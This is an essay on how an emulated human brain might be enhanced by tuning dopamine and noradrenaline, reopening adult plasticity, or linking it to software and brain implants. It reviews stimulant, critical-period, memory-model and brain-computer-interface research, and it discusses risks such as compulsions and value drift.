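Some of the human evidence comes from COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. One common version of its gene, val, makes a more active enzyme than the other, met, so people with two val copies presumably have less dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Mattay, Goldberg and colleagues (2003), in *Catechol O-methyltransferase val158-met genotype and individual variation in the brain response*, scanned people during a working memory task, with and without amphetamine, which raises dopamine. In people with two val copies, the drug made prefrontal activity more efficient at every level of difficulty. In people with two met copies, it had no effect at the easier levels and was harmful at the hardest.

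This is what an inverted U predicts, but the genetic evidence has not held up well. In 2013 Margaret Wardle and colleagues gave amphetamine to about 160 healthy young adults and could not confirm that COMT genotype changed its effect on performance. *Cortical Dopamine Transmission as Measured with the [11C]FLB 457* found that genotype did not influence how dopamine in the cortex responded to amphetamine. COMT genotype is therefore a poor guide to where a person is on the curve.

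Cools and D'Esposito describe another sign of a peak. Bromocriptine, which mainly stimulates D2 receptors, helped people with low working memory capacity and harmed people with high capacity. But pergolide, which also stimulates D1 receptors, helped the high-capacity group more. They suggest that the two drugs act mainly in different parts of the brain. They may be right, but a theory that can explain either result is hard to test.

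Chance can also make weak performers seem to benefit more. Suppose scores on two days correlate at 0.7 and a drug does nothing. Someone who scored 10 points below average on the placebo day will, on average, score only 7 below on the drug day, an apparent gain of 3 points.

The link between working memory capacity and dopamine is in doubt. Cools and D'Esposito relied on scans in which people with more capacity produced more dopamine in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. But a 2023 study of 94 healthy people, which Cools co-authored, found evidence against this link (van den Bosch, Hezemans and colleagues, *Evidence for absence of links between striatal dopamine synthesis capacity*).

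The evidence for a peak is strong in animals, but nobody can yet say with confidence which side of it a given person is on. An engineer would have to find the peak by testing the emulation at several settings.

### The mathematics of a peak

A simple formula for an inverted U is

P = Pmax − a(x − x*)²

where x is the level of the modulator, x* is the best level, and a sets how quickly performance, P, falls away on either side. Someone at level x₀ who takes a dose that adds δ changes their performance by

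ΔP = aδ[2(x* − x₀) − δ]

A dose helps only if it is less than twice the person's shortfall from the peak, x*. For someone one unit below the peak, a dose of one unit gains *a*, a dose of two gains nothing, and a dose of three loses 3*a*. For someone already at the peak, any dose δ causes a loss of *a*δ².

A real curve may not be quadratic. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that the exact form of the link between arousal and performance is still debated. But any smooth peak is roughly quadratic near the top, so the formula suits small adjustments better than large ones.

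Two tasks may have different peaks. If the best levels are a distance d apart and the brain uses one level midway between them, each task loses

a(d/2)²

With a = 4 and d = 4, each task loses 16 points at the compromise level. If the level were set to suit one task best, the other would lose 64 points, so the compromise halves the total loss.

Holding a goal steady may trade off against switching flexibly. Cools and D'Esposito propose that dopamine in the prefrontal cortex helps people keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions, while dopamine in the striatum helps them switch to a new goal. Too much in the prefrontal cortex would make a person repeat themselves, and too much in the striatum would make them distractible. When Angela Roberts and colleagues destroyed dopamine connections in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the monkeys became more distractible but shifted attention to a new rule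 more easily. Destroying dopamine connections in the striatum had the opposite effects.

Something similar happens in people with Parkinson's disease. In its early stages, the disease depletes dopamine mainly in the striatum and may raise it in the prefrontal cortex. Patients who had stopped their medication for a test were slow to switch between tasks, but less easily distracted than healthy people. Medication reduced their difficulty with switching and removed their advantage in resisting distraction.

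The tradeoff is not universal. *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* reports that too much D1 stimulation impaired working memory in rats but did not harm their ability to shift between rules, and it therefore proposes a family of curves instead of a single inverted U. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found that more dopamine in the striatum can improve working memory and reinforcement learning at once (*Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*). An engineer would need to measure the curve for each ability.

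### Stimulants in healthy people

If most healthy people are near their peaks, drugs that raise dopamine and noradrenaline should help them little on average. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of single doses in people who had slept normally. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Drug | Studies | Overall effect (95 per cent interval) | Functions that clearly improved |
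|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.21) | Updating working memory, 0.28 |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | 24 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.32) | Recall, 0.43; sustained attention, 0.42; self-restraint, 0.27 |
| Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.47) | None |

An effect of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Amphetamine's estimated effect equals methylphenidate's but has a wider range of uncertainty. Roberts and colleagues' data therefore cannot rule out a similar benefit, although they conclude that amphetamine does not improve thinking.

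The true averages may be smaller, because Roberts and colleagues could not get usable data from 22 other papers, many of which had found no effect. On the other hand, they used only the highest dose from each study, and a lower dose might have worked better if some of those doses were past the peak.

Most of these studies used short tests of one ability. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder problem, in which people chose the most valuable set of items that fit within a weight limit. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attempted eight such problems twice in each of four sessions, after taking methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. Neither they nor the researchers knew which they had taken.

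People solved about half the problems. The drugs did not clearly change that share, but the sets people chose while on them were slightly less valuable. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and made six more moves, but each move added less value. The first full set they tried was also less like the best one, which suggests they searched less systematically.

Bowman and colleagues also report that people who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug. Noise alone would weaken the link between two sessions without reversing it, so this looks like a real effect. But people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on amphetamine. Since the two drugs act in similar ways, this mismatch is a reason to doubt the details until another group repeats the experiment.

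Stimulants may remain popular because of their effect on motivation. *Enhancement stimulants* began with a trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on many tests of memory, creativity and self-control. The same researchers then asked users, who said the drugs helped their motivation as well as their thinking. Westbrook and colleagues likewise link dopamine in the striatum to being less deterred by effort. An emulation with more dopamine might work longer hours without thinking any better.

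### Finer control than a drug allows

A pill reaches the whole brain and takes hours to wear off. In an emulation, an engineer could raise dopamine in the prefrontal cortex alone, stimulate alpha-2 receptors but not alpha-1, or make the emulation hold its goals firmly during a calculation and more loosely when it ends. In the example with two peaks, separate settings would recover all 32 points lost to the compromise.

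Researchers can already run experiments of this kind on models. *A large-scale neural network model of the influence of neuromodulatory levels* describes a simulated prefrontal cortex in which the modellers set dopamine and noradrenaline separately. The simulation reproduced the inverted U for each, and the modellers used it to predict the effects of combinations that nobody had tested in animals, such as low dopamine with high noradrenaline. Its agreement with known results is only modest evidence that it is accurate, because the modellers set out to match those results.

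The evolutionary optimality challenge is to explain why we did not evolve such control ourselves, but to a large extent we did. *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory* shows that the density of D1 receptors varies between regions of the monkey cortex. The locus coeruleus contains groups of neurons that serve different areas, and its bursts adjust the cortex from moment to moment. An engineer who gave each region its own fixed level might be replacing this system with a cruder one.

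The human locus coeruleus has only about 50,000 neurons, or one for every 320,000 in the cortex. The noradrenaline they release spreads to neighbouring cells and takes time to clear. No mutation could give every synapse its own supply and change it within a millisecond, so the brain's lack of such precise control is plausibly a case of evolutionary incapacity.

Precise control of dopamine and noradrenaline is only useful with a way to choose the settings. To know when to abandon a line of thought, a mind has to compare it with the alternatives, as it does when deciding when to leave a grid of words. An engineer could build faster switches without knowing when to use them, so it would be safer to start by strengthening the brain's own signals and checking whether its decisions improve.

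The brain would also counteract some changes. Dopamine neurons have receptors that detect their own output and reduce it when it is high. Cools and D'Esposito suggest that these receptors may be more sensitive in people whose dopamine is already at a good level. Dopamine levels in the prefrontal cortex and the striatum also tend to move in opposite directions, so raising one can lower the other. An engineer could prevent this by fixing the levels, but then the emulation couldn't adjust them. Dopamine and noradrenaline also affect plasticity, so even a temporary change could have lasting effects.

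### Effects on motives

Changing dopamine can also change what a person wants. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, to help them move. Some of them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

In 2005 M. Leann Dodd and colleagues described 11 patients who had become compulsive gamblers while taking an agonist. In seven, the gambling started within three months of beginning the drug or raising the dose. In the other four it started later, but ended when they stopped taking the drug. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients. About 17 per cent of those on an agonist had at least one of these compulsions, compared with 7 per cent of the others.

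A survey cannot prove that the drug caused the compulsions, since doctors may prescribe agonists to patients who already differ from the others. But the timing of Dodd's cases suggests that the drug was the cause, and people without Parkinson's disease who take agonists for restless legs can develop the same compulsions. Most patients on agonists do not develop them, so other differences between people must matter too.

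One likely mechanism is that an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the dips in dopamine that normally follow a disappointing outcome, so people may learn less from their losses. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that Parkinson's patients learned better from good outcomes when on dopamine medication and better from bad outcomes when off it.

A small calculation shows how this could make a bad bet attractive. Suppose a bet wins £9 half the time and loses £10 the other half, for an average loss of 50p. Let V be the value a person has learned to expect from it. Each win closes a share g of the gap between V and £9, and each loss closes a share l of the gap between V and −£10. On average, V settles where

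g(9 − V) = l(V + 10)

If g and l are equal, V is −£0.50, the correct value. If the person learns half as much from losses as from wins, V is about £2.67, and they feel drawn to a bet that loses money on average.

This mechanism does not depend on food supply or any other bodily limit, so an emulation with more dopamine in its striatum could develop the same compulsions. Even without access to gambling, it could become fixated on whatever gave it occasional rewards, such as praise or a particular kind of puzzle. Tests of memory and attention would not detect the change. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* also lists paranoid ideas as a possible effect of excess dopamine, and these could affect how the emulation judged the people running it.

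Limiting the increase to the prefrontal cortex would reduce the danger if the engineer checked that dopamine signals in the striatum stayed normal. The operator should also agree with the emulation beforehand on when to reverse the change. Some patients hide their gambling or resist giving up the drug, and an emulation whose wants had changed might refuse the reversal.

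## Raising plasticity in an adult mind

Dopamine influences how much a synapse changes after a particular event. Other molecules limit how much it can change at all, and in many parts of the brain those limits tighten as an animal grows up. An engineer could loosen them in an emulated adult by editing its update rules, hoping it would learn a language or an instrument as easily as a child does.

### How critical periods close

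A critical period is a stretch of early life in which experience shapes a brain circuit unusually strongly. In classic experiments in the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of a kitten. *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* explains that signals from the two eyes compete for the same neurons in the visual cortex. If one eye stays shut during the critical period, the neurons come to respond mostly to the other, while closing an adult's eye has much less effect.

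In mice, this period runs from about 20 to 32 days after birth. Other circuits have their own timetables. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* reports critical periods for vocal behaviour, cognitive functions and emotional traits as well as the senses.

Several molecular brakes end a critical period. Perineuronal nets are meshes of sugars and proteins that form around certain neurons, many of them inhibitory, and stabilize their synapses. Nogo receptors respond to a protein in myelin and stop axons from sprouting. Lynx1 is a protein that attaches to receptors for acetylcholine, a neuromodulator involved in attention, and makes them less sensitive. An emulation might represent these brakes as lower learning rates or limits on new connections, so releasing them would mean changing those parameters.

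The evolutionary optimality challenge applies strongly here. Mutations that disable a gene are among the easiest to produce, so selection must have had many chances to remove Lynx1, yet mice and humans both still have it. Nobody is sure what the brakes on plasticity are for. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* calls the ecological benefit of such a narrow window of plasticity "unclear".

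### Releasing the brakes in animals

In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase, an enzyme that breaks down perineuronal nets. When they then closed one of each rat's eyes, the cortex came to respond more to the open eye, as it does in young animals. Mice born without the Nogo receptor also keep this plasticity as adults, according to *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity*. In 2010 Hirofumi Morishita and colleagues found the same in mice without Lynx1. These mice could also regain normal sight in an eye that had been shut when they were young.

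Researchers in these experiments usually test for renewed plasticity by closing one eye and checking whether this can again weaken its connections. The plasticity that lets an adult recover from a bad early experience also lets a new one do lasting damage.

Fear memories show a similar change. When a young rodent learns that a sound no longer signals a shock, it seems to lose the fear for good, but in an adult the fear often returns. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* reports that perineuronal nets appear in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, at about the age when this change happens. In 2009 Nadine Gogolla and colleagues dissolved the nets in adults and found that fears the animals learned afterwards could be erased, as in the young. Removing the nets might help an emulation with a phobia, but they presumably protect useful fears too, so an emulation without them might forget a danger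 after a few safe encounters.

Mice without Lynx1 are the best-known case of better learning followed by later brain damage. *The Prototoxin lynx1 Acts on Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptors to Balance Neuronal Activity* (2006), by Julie Miwa and colleagues, reports that these mice did better than normal on some tests of learning and memory. Their nicotinic receptors responded to about a tenth of the usual dose of nicotine. As the mice aged, holes appeared in their brain tissue. Nicotine made the damage worse, and removing some of the receptors reduced it, so overactive receptors were the likely cause.

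In *Enhancement in Motor Learning through Genetic Manipulation of the Lynx1 Gene*, Miwa and Walz (2012) found that such mice, at 8 to 12 weeks old, learned to balance on a turning rod better than normal mice. Older ones did so only when they received nicotine, so an experiment that ended at 12 weeks would have missed the loss of the benefit. Miwa and Walz suggest that degeneration had cancelled it out.

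This degeneration, which an emulation need not copy, probably isn't the only reason mice have kept the gene. It becomes serious after about a year, and few wild mice live that long, so losing Lynx1 must usually have done some harm earlier. One possible harm is poor attention, which other researchers have found in these mice along with abnormal development of the prefrontal circuits that control it. The gain in learning is also narrower than it seems. *Lynx Prototoxins* reports that the mice are better at associating one event with another but no better at several tests of memory for places and contexts.

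The mice in these studies lacked Lynx1 from conception. In *Lynx1 suppression reopens the window for effective rehabilitation after stroke in mice* (2026), Nakanishi, Itokazu and colleagues reduced Lynx1 only in adults. They damaged the part of the cortex that controls the front paws and then trained the mice to reach for food pellets. Training helped if it began one week after the stroke but not four weeks after. Lynx1 levels near the injury fell during the first two weeks and were back to normal by the third. When the researchers kept Lynx1 low, late training also helped.

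In the treated mice, new synapses formed and old ones disappeared more often. About 43 per cent of the new connection sites were close to another new one, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. Mice with more of this clustering reached more accurately. In another experiment, the researchers injected a drug that lowers Lynx1 into the fluid around the brain three weeks after the stroke. They saw no side effects, but followed the mice for only four weeks after the injection, far too short to see the degeneration that Miwa found. They also warn that faster turnover of synapses across the whole brain could destabilize circuits.

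### Drugs that may reopen learning

The main human experiment involves absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing a reference note. People who have it usually started music lessons before about age six. In *Valproate reopens critical-period learning of absolute pitch* (2013), Gervain, Vines and colleagues gave young men either a placebo or valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Valproate blocks enzymes that help switch off genes, and drugs of this kind can restore visual plasticity in adult mice. For about ten minutes a day over a week, the men watched videos that paired six notes with six people's names. They then heard 18 notes and chose a name for each.

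The 11 men on valproate got 5.09 right on average, and the 12 on the placebo got 3.50. Guessing would give 3. After a break, 18 of the men swapped treatments and learned six new notes, and this time the valproate group scored 2.75 and the placebo group 3.33. Gervain and colleagues suggest that the first set of names interfered with the second. That is possible, but then the only evidence for the claim is a difference of about one and a half notes between two small groups. *Absolute pitch can be learned by some adults* points out that even the better score was far below real absolute pitch.

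Adults may not need a drug to learn absolute pitch. In *Learning fast and accurate absolute pitch judgment in adulthood*, Wong, Cheung and colleagues (2025) trained adult musicians online for about 21 hours each. By the end, they could name an average of seven of the 12 notes with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a stricter final test, the group's average score rose only from 14 to 32 per cent, but two people scored 89 and 78 per cent, and one of them had not begun music until the age of 24. These results cover only 12 of the 48 people who started, mostly because the others did too little training. But if some adults can learn absolute pitch with practice, the window for learning it never fully closes, and valproate may at best have sped up learning that was already possible.

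The evidence on psychedelic drugs is stronger, but it comes from mice. Young mice come to prefer a type of bedding that they associate with company, but adults normally don't. In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period*, Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues (2023) found that adults could learn this preference two days after a single dose of psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine. This ability was gone within a week for ketamine, but lasted two weeks for psilocybin, three for LSD and at least four for ibogaine.

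The drugs affected plasticity selectively. In one reward area, they restored the ability of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonds, to weaken certain signals between neurons. They left ordinary signalling unchanged and had no effect on how mice learned to like cocaine. Nardou and colleagues call this metaplasticity, a change in how readily synapses can change. An engineer might copy this by making an emulation's synapses more changeable only when a particular signal is present. But social learning is risky to reopen, because the emulation's preferences might then depend heavily on the company it kept during those weeks.

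### Why faster learning shortens memory

A simple model shows how learning faster could make an adult brain lose older memories. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, describes N synapses that are each either weak or strong. Every new memory changes each synapse with probability q, the learning rate. A change erases whatever the synapse stored before.

A new memory alters about qN synapses. The other memories create random noise that grows as √N, so the strength of the new memory's trace, relative to noise, starts near q√N. A synapse escapes change by the next t memories with probability (1 − q)^t, which is close to e^(−qt) when q is small. The trace is therefore

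S(t) = q√N · e^(−qt)

If a memory is lost when S falls to 1, it lasts for

t = ln(q√N) / q

further memories. With 100 million synapses, √N is 10,000. This table shows the results for three learning rates:

| Learning rate, q | Initial strength of the trace | Memories stored before it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00027 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 69 |

Memories last longest at the lowest rate, but their traces are so faint that a partial reminder might not bring them back. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.1 makes each new memory ten times as vivid but cuts its lifetime by 85 per cent.

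An emulation whose learning rate suddenly rose would lose memories from before the change even sooner than new ones, because the old memories start weaker than those that replace them. A fresh trace of strength 100 would have lasted through 460 more memories at the old rate, but it lasts through only 46 at the new one.

Adding synapses barely extends how long memories last. At a rate of 0.01, doubling the number of synapses extends the lifetime from 460 memories to 495. At a rate of 0.1, the network would need more than 10^42 synapses to make memories last that long.

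Brains do much better than this, probably because their synapses are more complicated. In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a cascade model, in which a synapse is still either weak or strong but also has hidden levels that determine how easily it switches. Each time experience confirms its present state, the synapse may move to a level where that state is harder to reverse. New memories can then form quickly in the easily changed synapses while older memories survive in the others. A memory's trace fades roughly as 1/t instead of exponentially, and its lifetime grows as √N, where N is the number of synapses.

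*Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) improved on this with a model that resembles a row of connected beakers. The water level in the first, smallest beaker represents the strength of the synapse. Learning adds or removes water, and the change slowly spreads through narrower and narrower tubes to larger and larger beakers. If something briefly disturbs the first beaker, the others later push it back towards its old level. The memory trace fades as 1/√t, and its lifetime grows almost in proportion to N, the number of synapses. For 100 million synapses, that suggests millions of memories instead of hundreds, although the exact number depends on details of the synapse.

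If real synapses work like this, an engineer could speed up the first beaker and leave the slow ones alone, and old memories would be safer than the simple formula implies. But Benna and Fusi found that performance falls drastically if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. An engineer who doubled A₊, the constant for strengthening, without adjusting the constant for weakening could destroy this advantage. A scan might also miss the hidden levels if they are chemical, in which case the emulation's oldest memories would be no better protected than those from the week before the scan.

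An emulation could remove one cause of the problem, the limited strengths of biological synapses. Fusi cites an estimate that these synapses have at most 26 distinguishable strengths, while an emulation could store each strength as a number with millions of possible values. If strengths had no upper or lower limit, new memories would add to old ones instead of replacing them, and capacity would grow in proportion to N. However, the emulation would no longer learn by human rules, and very strong synapses would upset the balance between excitation and inhibition unless the engineer regularly scaled all the strengths down together.

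### What keeps adult character stable

These models describe separate memories, but experience also shapes habits, attachments and values. Adults are fairly stable in these respects. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies of personality. Over about seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. People still change in similar ways as they age, and most become more conscientious and emotionally stable between 20 and 40.

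The rise in stability with age looks like the closing of a critical period, but it could also come from adults settling into jobs, marriages and friendships that keep encouraging the same behaviour. Theodore Newcomb studied women who became more liberal at Bennington College in the 1930s, many of them from conservative families. Most were still liberal in the 1960s. Newcomb thought this was partly because they had chosen husbands and friends who shared their views.

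Twin studies can separate some of these influences. In 2014, Daniel Briley and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 21,000 pairs of siblings and concluded that personality becomes more stable with age mainly because of the environment. But "environment" in such studies includes any lasting mark that experience has left on the brain, so they can't distinguish the effect of a stable job from that of a synapse that has stopped changing.

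Adult plasticity is high enough for character to change. In 2017, Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies of therapy and other interventions and found that personality traits shifted by about a third of a standard deviation on average, typically within six months. Stable surroundings probably explain much of why adult character usually stays the same.

*An Adolescent Sensitive Period for Social Dominance Hierarchy Plasticity* reports that adult mice without Lynx1 had social ranks as steady as those of normal mice when nobody interfered. But when researchers forced mice to lose contests, the adults without Lynx1 changed rank as normal adolescents do. Social rank in mice is very different from human values, but the result suggests that high plasticity might have little effect on character until circumstances change, and then a large one.

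An emulation might lose its body, its family and its job in one day and then spend most of its time with the people who run it. Suppose that each day one of its attitudes moves 0.01 per cent of the remaining distance towards whatever its surroundings encourage. After a year, the attitude would have moved 3.6 per cent of the way. If the emulation learned ten times faster, the attitude would have moved 31 per cent. The emulation might welcome some of this change. The danger is value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that it did not intend and would not have endorsed beforehand. For example, praise from the operators might slowly make the emulation less willing to disagree with them.

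### Protecting an emulation that learns faster

The simplest precaution is to raise plasticity only where a task needs it. Pizzorusso's team treated only the visual cortex, and Nakanishi and colleagues changed only the tissue beside the injury in most of their experiments. An engineer could raise plasticity only in an emulation's auditory cortex while it learned to name musical notes, then return the setting to normal. This suits narrow skills of perception and movement, but learning to do philosophy or manage people would involve the regions that also support the emulation's values.

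Raising plasticity in one region can also affect regions that were left alone. Suppose the emulation's amygdala has learned to respond to the pattern of activity that a growling dog produces in the auditory cortex. If the auditory cortex reorganizes, the growl may produce a different pattern. The emulation could then lose its fear of dogs, or become afraid of some harmless sound, even though the synapses in its amygdala have not changed.

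A finer method is to protect individual synapses. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues estimated how much each connection in an artificial network mattered to the tasks it had already learned, and made the important ones harder to change. The network then learned a series of video games and forgot much less of the earlier ones. But the method needs a score for each old task. Kindness and honesty have no score like a game's, so an engineer would have to rely on imperfect tests and might leave important synapses unprotected.

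Replaying old memories is another option, and sleeping brains seem to do something like it already. But in the simple model, each replay overwrites other memories just as a new experience does. At a learning rate of 0.1, a memory lasts through about 69 others, so an emulation that rehearsed 60 old memories in rotation would have room for only about nine new ones in each round. More complicated synapses and the overlap between real memories would both loosen this limit. Timing also matters, since in Benna and Fusi's model three repetitions produced the strongest memory when they were about 40 seconds apart. Someone would also have to choose what to replay, and nobody knows which of a person's memories support a particular value.

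Restoring a saved state offers the most complete protection, but it erases everything learned since the save. Restoring only the synapses that seem to have gone wrong would keep more of that learning, but the rest of the brain would have adapted to the changed synapses and might not work well with the old ones.

The operator also has to notice value drift. If the emulation's values shift by 2 per cent a month and the alarm sounds only when they differ by 5 per cent from the previous month, it will never sound, even though the values will have changed by about 38 per cent after two years. It would be better to compare the emulation with the state saved before the change in plasticity. The operator could even run that earlier copy and ask whether it approves of what the emulation now believes and wants. Its answer would be some evidence of drift, since value drift is by definition a change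 that the earlier mind would not have endorsed. But the earlier copy would lack the experience behind the new views, so it might reject changes that came from learning something true.

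## Connecting an emulation to software and external memory

An engineer could leave the emulated brain unchanged and connect it to existing programs for tasks that brains do badly, such as exact arithmetic and word-for-word recall. People get much of this benefit from a phone, so the question is how much a closer connection would add.

### Three levels of connection

| Connection | What goes into the brain | What comes out of it | What needs translating | Where it breaks |
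|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated senses and hands | Text, pictures and sound | Typing, speech and gestures | Almost nothing, because the person could already read and type | The emulation must know what to look for |
| Direct link to neurons | Activity written into chosen neurons | Words or commands decoded from other neurons | Activity into meaning, and meaning into activity | The brain's code changes as it learns, and the decoder may pick up private thoughts |
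| Store triggered by brain states | A record that comes to mind unasked | A running summary of the brain's activity | Brain states into search keys, and records into usable activity | Irrelevant or false records arrive as if remembered |

An emulation with a simulated body could use a search engine on a simulated screen, without anyone having to decode its brain. But it would have to realize it needed a fact before it could look it up. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the example of an economist who could use an idea from physics but doesn't know enough physics to ask for it.

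A store triggered by brain states might solve the economist's problem. A program would summarize the emulation's current activity as a list of numbers, x, and compare it with a key, k, attached to each record. One common measure of similarity is

s = (x · k) / (|x| |k|)

which is 1 when the two patterns match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If s passes a threshold, the program writes the record into the brain.

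The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose each summary has 100 independent numbers and the threshold is 0.5. An unrelated key passes about once in 20 million comparisons, so each search of 100 million records would return about five irrelevant ones. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes nearly all of these but also blocks some good matches. For example, s is only about 0.55 if the old pattern returns mixed with one and a half times as much unrelated activity.

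### Every brain has its own code

Early sensory areas have similar maps in most people, but experience determines which neurons come to represent "inflation" or "my grandmother". Nick Bostrom used this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue against copying knowledge directly from one brain to another. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of the book, explains that brains have no standard format for concepts. This is also a problem for linking a brain to a database.

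Someone or something therefore has to keep learning the code. Suppose an emulation represents danger and food as two perpendicular directions of neural activity, and a fixed decoder reads along those directions. If further learning rotates the code by 30 degrees, a thought of danger produces a danger signal at 87 per cent of its old strength (cos 30°) and a false food signal at 50 per cent (sin 30°). Laura Driscoll and colleagues found such shifts in real brains in 2017. Neurons in the parietal cortex of mice changed their roles over several weeks, although the mice kept performing the same task well.

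The brain can do some of the learning needed to use a new connection. Sotala and Valpola point out that cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve through only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet many users learn to understand speech without lip-reading. They also describe a display that turns camera images into touch on the tongue. At first it tickles, but with practice people begin to perceive objects through it.

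This flexibility has limits. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with signals from their motor cortex, then changed how the program translated those signals. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new translation relied on combinations of activity their neurons already produced, but did much worse if it required unfamiliar ones. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues found that monkeys could learn to produce new combinations with days of practice.

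### What implants can do now

Speech implants show how well software can learn to decode brain activity. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis. Their system produced 62 words a minute, about 24 per cent of them wrong, using a 125,000-word vocabulary. The following year, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5 per cent accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size in Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in his brain. According to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026), Harrell has since used the system independently every day for two years, with 99 per cent accuracy.

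The method also works in a tonal language. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) describes a woman with ALS who has one implant for speech and another for its tones. After more than a month of training, the system decoded her attempts to speak at about 80 characters a minute with over 95 per cent accuracy, and her silent speech at about 110 characters a minute with over 90 per cent accuracy.

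A device that decodes silent speech has to distinguish what a person means to send from what they are only thinking. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, and found that the implant could also pick up numbers people were silently counting. They added a password that people could imagine saying to switch the decoder on. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that a decoded thought counts as communication only once the person has selected and confirmed it, and that as implants improve, this step will increasingly limit their speed.

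Writing to the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. They used each patient's recordings to build a model that predicted, from the firing of one group of neurons, how a second group would fire when the patient successfully stored a picture. Stimulating the second group in the predicted pattern improved short-term memory by 37 per cent.

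A 2024 follow-up by Brent Roeder and colleagues used fixed stimulation patterns for categories of picture. Memory changed clearly in 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Nearly all the improvements were in people with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, so this is evidence for a treatment rather than an enhancement. The prosthesis helped patients store what they were looking at, but did not supply facts they hadn't seen.

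Researchers have written a simple new memory into mice. In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues stimulated the cells that respond to a particular smell at the same time as a pathway that signals something unpleasant. The mice later avoided the real smell, which they had never encountered. The experiment relied on knowing which cells detect that smell, and nobody has equivalent knowledge for an abstract idea such as inflation.

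### What an emulation escapes

Surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and electrodes damage the tissue around them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about ways to increase human intelligence, points out that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record. An emulation has none of these problems. A program could read every simulated neuron without noise and write to any of them, whereas Harrell's implant has 256 electrodes in a cortex of about 16 billion neurons.

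Training a decoder would be easier too. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls the need to collect data from each patient separately a major barrier to speech implants. An engineer could reset an emulation to exactly the same state before showing it each of a thousand different words. The resulting decoder would also work on fresh copies of that emulation, though not on emulations of other people, and would become less accurate as the copies learned different things.

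Even with perfect recordings, the engineer would have to work out what each pattern stood for by asking the emulation or watching what it did. That is manageable for spoken words, but much harder for a half-formed idea that the emulation could not describe.

### Is access or thought the bottleneck?

Bostrom doubted that brain–computer links would produce superintelligence, even apart from the medical risks. The eye already sends the brain millions of bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. More input would not make people think faster unless most of the rest of the brain also improved.

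Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

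Slow fingers do not seem to be the main cause. In one record solution of a Rubik's cube by a blindfolded player, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds first. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player took in

65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits a second

before making the moves that solved it. Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would communicate no faster than a telephone call. By their method, Willett's 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second, even before subtracting errors.

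The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, finds the case for conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Jiang adds that the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. A direct link might reach such a stream, but there is no good evidence yet that one exists.

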